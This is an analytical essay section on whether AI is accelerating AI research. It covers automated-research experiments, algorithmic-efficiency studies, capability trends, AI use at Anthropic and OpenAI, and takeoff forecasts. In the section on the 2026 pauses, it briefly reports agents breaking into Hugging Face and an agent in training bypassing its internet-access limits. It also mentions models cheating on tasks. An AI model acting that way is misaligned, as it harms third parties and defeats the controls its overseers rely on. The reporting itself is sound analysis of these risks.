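Tests of AI working alone avoid these problems because they have no human participants who could refuse to join. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one that the company repeats for every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

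This is rapid progress on a real part of AI research, about four doublings in eleven months. But the starting code must have been at least 52 times slower than necessary, and the code for a laboratory's largest training runs probably has less room for improvement. The human figure also measures only how long a person needs to reach a fourfold gain, not how far the same person could get in a week.

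Anthropic also gave AI agents a research problem in weak-to-strong generalization. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervising model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

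In a later, larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small language models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results. A separate program scored the methods on several benchmarks and rejected any that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

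The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

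Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods, so it partly reflects luck. If all 150 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by random noise, the top score would still have been about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

In a fairer comparison from the same study, the agents started from a human researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so once people have defined a problem and a way to score it, they may add little by suggesting where to start.

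In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. This comes close to AI building its own successor, but only for one stage of the work. The early version had already received some alignment training, and fixing faults such as sycophancy doesn't make a model better at research.

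### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that has no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed so much that a model may no longer be reliable. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

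The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments. This was better than the project's collaborators had predicted. Of the 11 who answered, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, which failed, and argued that no such method could work. AI reviewers raised many of the objections the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, although that agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

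Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its ability to do AI research. Even so, the papers were weak enough that a kinder reviewer would also have rejected them. The study is decent evidence that the agents available in mid-2026 couldn't reliably take over whole research projects, but it doesn't show how long that will remain true. Earlier runs with the model's reasoning switched off produced even worse papers, so this ability may be improving too.

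Agents do better when they have a score, partly because it lets them find a rare success among many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of being a real improvement. After 150 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded is 95%, and a reliable score shows which one. Without a score, the agent has to judge for itself which attempt was good. The people who chose the problem and decided how to measure success have also already done part of the research.

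A score also makes mistakes easier to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard to supervise, its results can look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and AI miss. A laboratory could then seem to be making fast progress while building on false results.

The implications for acceleration depend on how much of AI research has a usable score. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much leading laboratories depend on open-ended research. By Amdahl's law, research would speed up steeply only if AI took over at least nine tenths of the work.

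AI may also be getting better at the part of research that requires judgement. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the human's choice in 51% of cases. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test can't show that AI has better judgement overall. The rise between the two models is more informative, though it relies on one AI model to judge another.

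AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing score, and developers could then train agents to produce research the reviewers approve of. In the NeurIPS test, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both final papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

### Algorithms on a fixed amount of compute

Even excellent AI researchers would have to work with the chips they had. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a widely used estimate, based on hundreds of models, that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used experiments to look for the source of this gain.

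They began by removing improvements from a small modern model (ablation) and measuring how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network that the transformer replaced. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other untested changes raised the total to about 76 times, which is still almost 300 times too small.

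Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to a typical large training run of 2023 gave the following gains.

| Improvement | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352 times | Yes |
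| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Other improvements included in the estimate | 2.6 times | No |
| Together | About 3,360 times | |

The first two improvements account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from using the same few ideas with increasing compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In one example, a series of ever larger models improves by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

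This would weaken a software intelligence explosion in two ways. First, on a fixed stock of chips, old ideas would stop becoming more valuable, which would leave only the gains that don't depend on scale. Those gains are about 1.1-fold a year, so the returns to research, $r$, would be only about 0.1. Second, new ideas would be harder to recognise, because a method that works very well at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, or even worse than the old method. Josephson considers this a key crux in the debate.

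However, the figure of 1.1 is too pessimistic for a laboratory that already has a lot of chips. If a laboratory had still been training LSTMs in 2023 and had then discovered the transformer, it would have gained about 352-fold without buying any hardware. With a fixed stock of chips, it would miss only the further gain from scaling up. The experiments therefore allow for large improvements, but suggest that these are rare and that the gains between them are much smaller. An explosion would probably require AI to find several ideas as important as the transformer in quick succession.

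The size of the effect is also uncertain. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Their trend starts at $10^{16}$ operations, and they extended it to $1.3\times10^{22}$, about a million times as many. When they varied the difference between the two trends by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the gain. But researchers might have found better settings for large LSTMs if they had kept working on them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested a similar kind of scale-dependence on data from published models and found it negligible. Those models differed in many ways at once, so the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence that the effect exists, though neither study can measure it well for the largest models.

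The experiments also leave out changes in data and methods introduced after 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data. It adds that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and that correcting them makes an explosion look more likely, while the dependence on scale makes it look less likely. The experiments also omit reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to these models was worth as much as ten times the training compute, but the models also cost much more to run.

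### Experiments that could settle the compute question

Statistical work hasn't settled whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, and Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the same analysis. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose controlled experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Experiment | What it would show |
|---|---|
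| Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets | How much a shortage of compute reduces their discoveries |
| Test the same algorithms in small and large training runs | Whether researchers can find useful methods cheaply |
| Vary the algorithms and the training data separately | How much software progress comes from better data |

The first test is the most direct. Suppose equally skilled teams work on the same problem with 1, 10 or 100 units of compute. If the teams with the least compute find nearly as many methods that still work at large scale as the others do, a fixed stock of chips would not hold back automated research much. If the number of such methods rises almost in proportion to compute, extra AI researchers would achieve little without more chips.

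Gundlach and colleagues have run a small version of the second experiment. The first probably had no well-known result by September 2026. When Cunningham and colleagues discussed experimental compute as a bottleneck that month, they cited only Whitfill and Wu's estimates and Ho and Whitfill's proposal. The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study would be suitable subjects, since their training time and number are easy to change. In that study, the five agents working on sycophancy closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read each other's results and 17% when they couldn't. This hints that teamwork helps, though it compares only two runs.

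Ho and Whitfill warn that such experiments may be impractical at the scale that matters most. Testing whether a method works in the largest training runs requires running one, which only a few companies can afford. One reader of their proposal would rather study the abilities AI still needs to do researchers' work, such as learning from fewer examples and learning on the job. As a cheaper option, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

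## The measured pace of progress and AI use inside laboratories

AI companies rarely run controlled experiments on their own research, but as AI takes on more of it, they and outside groups record how much of the work AI does, how much research the companies produce, and how fast their models improve. Each of these can change without the others. AI could write most of a company's code without the company discovering anything sooner, and models could improve faster because the company bought more chips. The feedback loop hypothesis is specifically that models improve faster because AI is doing the research.

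### Progress since 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year. A tenfold gain in effective compute corresponds to roughly 15 points, so these rates agree with the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues calculated from chips, spending and algorithms.

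The pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024 and then stayed about the same for two years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, driven by reasoning models. The acceleration looks like a one-off jump from a new method. AI systems doing research can hardly have caused it, because Anthropic released its first coding agent only in February 2025, and trials from that spring found no speed-up among experienced programmers using AI.

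Time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, changed pace at about the same time. GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, of about 12 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 |
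| From 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |

The pace in the last row is 2.2 times the pace in the first, which is a modest acceleration. The last row's pace may be slightly overestimated, because METR revised its method in March 2026, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. The early evidence of a speed-up was even weaker, since METR's first report based it on only six data points, according to the commentary *METR Time Horizons*.

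A doubling time of four months agrees with the ECI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% reliability. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would double three times a year.

METR's tasks are now too short to measure the newest models. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours and regards longer measurements as unreliable. Under METR's formula with a slope of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 73% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon completes 88%. If the test has ten such tasks, the two models differ by only one or two successes, so luck could double or halve the measured horizon. We therefore can't tell from horizons whether the pace changed again in 2026.

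### A faster pace at Anthropic

The best evidence of a more recent acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, which four METR researchers examined for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

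The main public evidence of faster progress is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The measured pace depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Estimates of the speed-up rose as newer models entered the data, from at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 documentation to about 1.7 in the documentation for a later Haiku model, and then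 to METR's 1.9.

Earlier in the year, Benjamin Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was one data point, and that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain it. The later models weaken that objection. METR is also confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders by adopting methods they have already proved, even if no one's research has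 sped up. METR also notes that Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase.

AECI also consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, so progress on vaguer work may have been slower. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that AECI had sometimes understated how much more useful models were becoming.

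Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports a worry that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. The public figures make some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but anyone who accepts the factor of two is mostly trusting METR's judgement. Even the upper figure of three would count as modest here.

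### AI, compute and catching up

METR's tentative estimate is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026, with other causes probably more important in late 2025. The economics researcher Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. The difference comes from experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also speed up research by running more experiments. Tadepalli uses this equation:

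$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}E^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour by people and AI together, and $E$ is experimental compute. If AI doubles effective labour, and the company keeps up by raising its experimental compute to twice what it would otherwise have been, software progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46%, so AI is directly responsible for a little under half of the gain.

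Tadepalli reasons that Anthropic had a strong incentive to make such an increase in compute, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. That makes the extra compute partly a consequence of AI, so one could fairly credit AI with some of its effect. But a speed-up that needs more chips is weak evidence for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli's lower share is therefore more relevant to whether such an explosion is likely.

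Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the speed-up to faster growth in inputs such as spending. They don't settle how much AI contributed.

According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity increased about 1,000-fold between the start of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, or roughly fivefold a year. But steady growth at that rate doesn't by itself accelerate progress, because each fivefold increase adds the same amount to a model's ECI score. Compute could explain a faster pace only if it grew faster than before or if researchers found a better use for it, as they did with reasoning models.

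Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research concerns whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

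METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Given this uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. In November, McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company's own analysis and an account of where it stands against its safety policy.

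### How much of the work AI does

The figures for AI use have risen much more than the pace of progress. The companies themselves produced all the AI-use figures in the table. The automation index comes from a September 2026 post by Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development, and the "research intern" comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

| Measure | What it means | Reported change |
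|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code | Share of the code added to the company's software that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025; over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | Lines merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026; 26% in August |
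| OpenAI's automated "research intern" | A system that does well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction | Reached in September 2026 |

None of these figures measures how fast research goes. The share of code written by Claude is especially easy to misread. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and Claude does 80% of the writing without taking any human time, the engineer still has 60% of the old work left and is about 1.7 times as fast. Counting lines of code is no better, since a program can be long because it is badly written.

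The automation index comes closer to measuring research, because it covers whole pieces of work. But Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece, so a change in how those models rate work could change the result. The index also may not reflect the speed of research, since Claude might lead many small projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. OpenAI's definition leaves the choice of research priorities to people, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

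METR heard something similar at Anthropic, where AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own. There were signs, though, that its independent work would soon matter more.

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model also reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers come from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that the results provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity.

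A broader survey of technical workers by METR (2026) found smaller gains. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial in which programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A preliminary look at some respondents' published work suggested that the highest answers were too high. The upward trend in these surveys is probably real, but I put little weight on any single multiple.

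### From faster tasks to finished research

Even if reports of large individual gains are accurate, the pace of AI progress could have risen much less. We can use Tadepalli's equation to estimate how much less, assuming that compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its old rate. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, algorithms account for about 45% of yearly growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and hardware and spending account for the rest.

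| Gain in researchers' productivity | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.3 times |

A twelvefold gain would roughly double the overall pace, which is about what METR estimated for Anthropic. Large personal gains are therefore compatible with models improving only twice as fast. The match doesn't confirm the twelvefold figure, because the exponents are rough and catching up or extra experiments could explain part of the doubling.

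Some of the speedup from AI is lost within the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. The remedy is for AI to review code too, but the company would then depend on AI to catch AI's mistakes.

In ordinary software development, more of the gain is lost between coding and release. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). AI research may lose less, since a better training method is useful to its developer even if customers never hear of it, but it also has steps that faster coding doesn't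 speed up.

Naam bases his case for slow progress on how AI performs on researchers' actual work. OpenAI has published its agents' success rates on internal research tasks of different lengths for January to July 2026, with an update in November. Google DeepMind has released a similar chart for a single period. By Naam's reading, the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates of these lengths based on the ECI and METR's tasks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

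Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers, while a company would time specialists who know the project and may be up to ten times as fast. The remaining three- or fourfold gap is probably because the company's work is messier than benchmark tasks, which have to be ones a computer can score.

For judging acceleration, the trend matters more than the level. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. This seriously challenges using METR's horizon to estimate how soon AI can take over research. The finding is weaker evidence about how fast AI improves, because the tasks change. When researchers find that an agent can handle one kind of job, they start giving it harder and vaguer jobs of the same length, so its success rate may hardly change even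 though the agent has become much better. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would avoid this problem.

Naam's earlier essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation implies a much smaller shortfall, with each ECI point raising research effort by 9% when 15% was needed. But with the smaller gains from METR's survey, the loop would have to be roughly 4 to 7 times as strong. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much AI helps researchers, which is also what the companies measure worst.

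METR found no significant obstacles in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop Anthropic's progress from continuing over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of these obstacles, along with other material. The finding also doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising or settle at its new level.

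### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also choose to slow down, and two of them did so briefly in 2026. In August, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. It held off its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Development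 has evidently continued since. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic finished training another internal model in September or October, and OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, whereas cancelling out a doubled pace would mean stopping for half of it.

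## Forecasts of the time from weak to strong AI

Most AI forecasts give a date when some kind of AI will arrive. A few give the time between the arrival of two kinds, which is more useful for judging acceleration because a late takeoff can be as fast as an early one. But we can infer the pace from that time only if we know how much progress is needed to get from one kind to the other. For example, going from weak AGI to superintelligence in 33 months would mean an average speed-up of 3.6 times if the step would take ten years at the recent pace, but almost no speed-up if it would take only three.

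### Metaculus on the gap

In the Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked how long after the first weak AGI the first superintelligent AI would appear. An older Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), is about a superintelligent "oracle", which usually means a system that answers questions but doesn't act.

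| Date | End of the gap | Median | Middle half of the combined forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Superintelligent AI | 42 months | 12 months to 12 years | 283 |
| March 2025 | Superintelligent oracle | 19 months | 5 months to 8 years | 233 |
| July 2025 | Superintelligent AI | 30 months | 8 months to 10 years | 320 |
| October 2025 | Superintelligent AI | 33 months | 9 months to 11 years | 332 |
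| October 2025 | Superintelligent oracle | 22 months | 5 months to 13 years | 240 |

The median on casens's question fell by a year between November 2024 and July 2025 and then rose slightly, but these changes are small compared with the spread of the forecast. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters collectively gave a 1% chance to a gap of less than a day between weak and strong AI, and a 12% chance to one of more than 50 years. They had no firm view on whether the gap would last months or a decade. These forecasts predate the models of 2026.

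The starting point may also be set too late if "weak AGI" means passing the four tests in Metaculus's question on weakly general AI. The last test reported as outstanding is an Atari game that developers have little commercial reason to attempt. Models could improve for years before anybody tried it, and the measured time from weak to strong AI would then be short even if progress had never sped up.

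### Subtracting one date from another

Subtracting one forecast arrival date from another is an unreliable way to estimate the gap. In late October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for weakly general AI on Anthony's question, and June 2033 for general AI on the harder question. These dates are 68 months apart, about twice the 33 months that forecasters expected between weak AGI and superintelligence, even though superintelligence should be harder to reach than general AI.

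Part of the explanation is that the questions attract different people. About 1,700 and 1,800 forecasters answered the two date questions, but only 332 answered the one about the gap. The harder question also requires a robot to assemble a model car, which could delay general AI, as the question defines it, for reasons unrelated to intellectual work.

Even one perfectly consistent forecaster could give such answers, because the difference between two medians is not the median difference. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

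| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2028 | 2034 | 6 years |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| Median | 2028 | 2034 | 1 year |

Subtracting the median dates gives six years, but the gap is one year in two of the three futures.

By July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed median forecasts of August 2028 for the easier milestone and October 2032 for the harder one. The gap had narrowed to about 50 months, but more than half of the narrowing came from the easier milestone's median moving ten months later, which is no reason to expect a faster takeoff.

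### From automated coder to superintelligence

The most detailed public model of the gap is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It starts with an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The next milestone is an AI that matches the best human researcher's "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. At that point, people are no longer needed in AI research. Later milestones include an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work, which is close to strong AI as defined here. The last is superintelligence, which must surpass the best people by twice as much as they surpass the median professional.

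Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the model with his own estimates and then adjusted the results by judgement.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model's result | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the second figure mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought companies with plenty of AI labour would move to research that needs less compute.

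The model assumes that faster coding helps less and less as experimental compute runs short, so the fastest takeoffs depend on research taste. If nothing else improved after full automation, AI's boost to software research would keep doubling, but each doubling could take more or less time than the last. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median estimates in the newer model, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling lasts two months, five doublings take about five and a half months in the first case and 15 in the second. The doublings still get shorter in 38% of the newer model's simulations, and growing compute can lead to superintelligence even when they don't.

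Many of the model's inputs are guesses, and some strongly affect its forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model, compared with eight in METR's own model. One of the 33 controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, and changing it could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

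*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group's revision with forecasts by Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, relies less on that parameter and gives most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19. The switch to uplift mainly affects when the gap begins. The model also now includes the time needed to train each new system, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and so lengthens the gap.

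Much of Halstead's final forecast is judgement. For the time from automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, he randomly assigned each simulation a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no limit. At least half of his simulations therefore reach that level within five years, whatever the model calculates. He set these limits because he thought automating hardware research would make longer takeoffs unlikely. He also allowed for unknown delays by giving a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months.

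All three forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Pauses like those of 2026, or new laws, could lengthen the actual gap without proving the model wrong.

### What AI researchers expect

In 2023, AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of machine-learning researchers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The survey defined this as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years, after AI has automated most research and development. That would be steep by the convention used here, and the definition covers all technology, which should be harder to speed up than AI alone.

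The result shows that many researchers took the idea seriously, but it does not mean the field put the chance at 53%. If 53% of respondents said 50% and everyone else said 5%, the average would be 29%. Answers also depend heavily on wording. The AI Futures Project notes that the same survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

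A more recent paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026), cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Its 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan reports that they wrote in a personal capacity.

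The paper also reports that under some models, progress could become ten times as fast within a year and a half of full automation, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026). A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) adds that this assumes nothing gets in the way. The obstacles named in the paper include shortages of data and compute, models that cheat on their tasks, and training runs of three months or more.

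The simple growth equation gives close to a year and a half if the returns to research, $r$, are 3 and researchers never duplicate each other's work, but it gives eight and a half years in the earlier example, where $r$ is 1.2. A figure of a year and a half therefore requires either a large jump at the start or fairly high returns. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* reports that the authors describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect.

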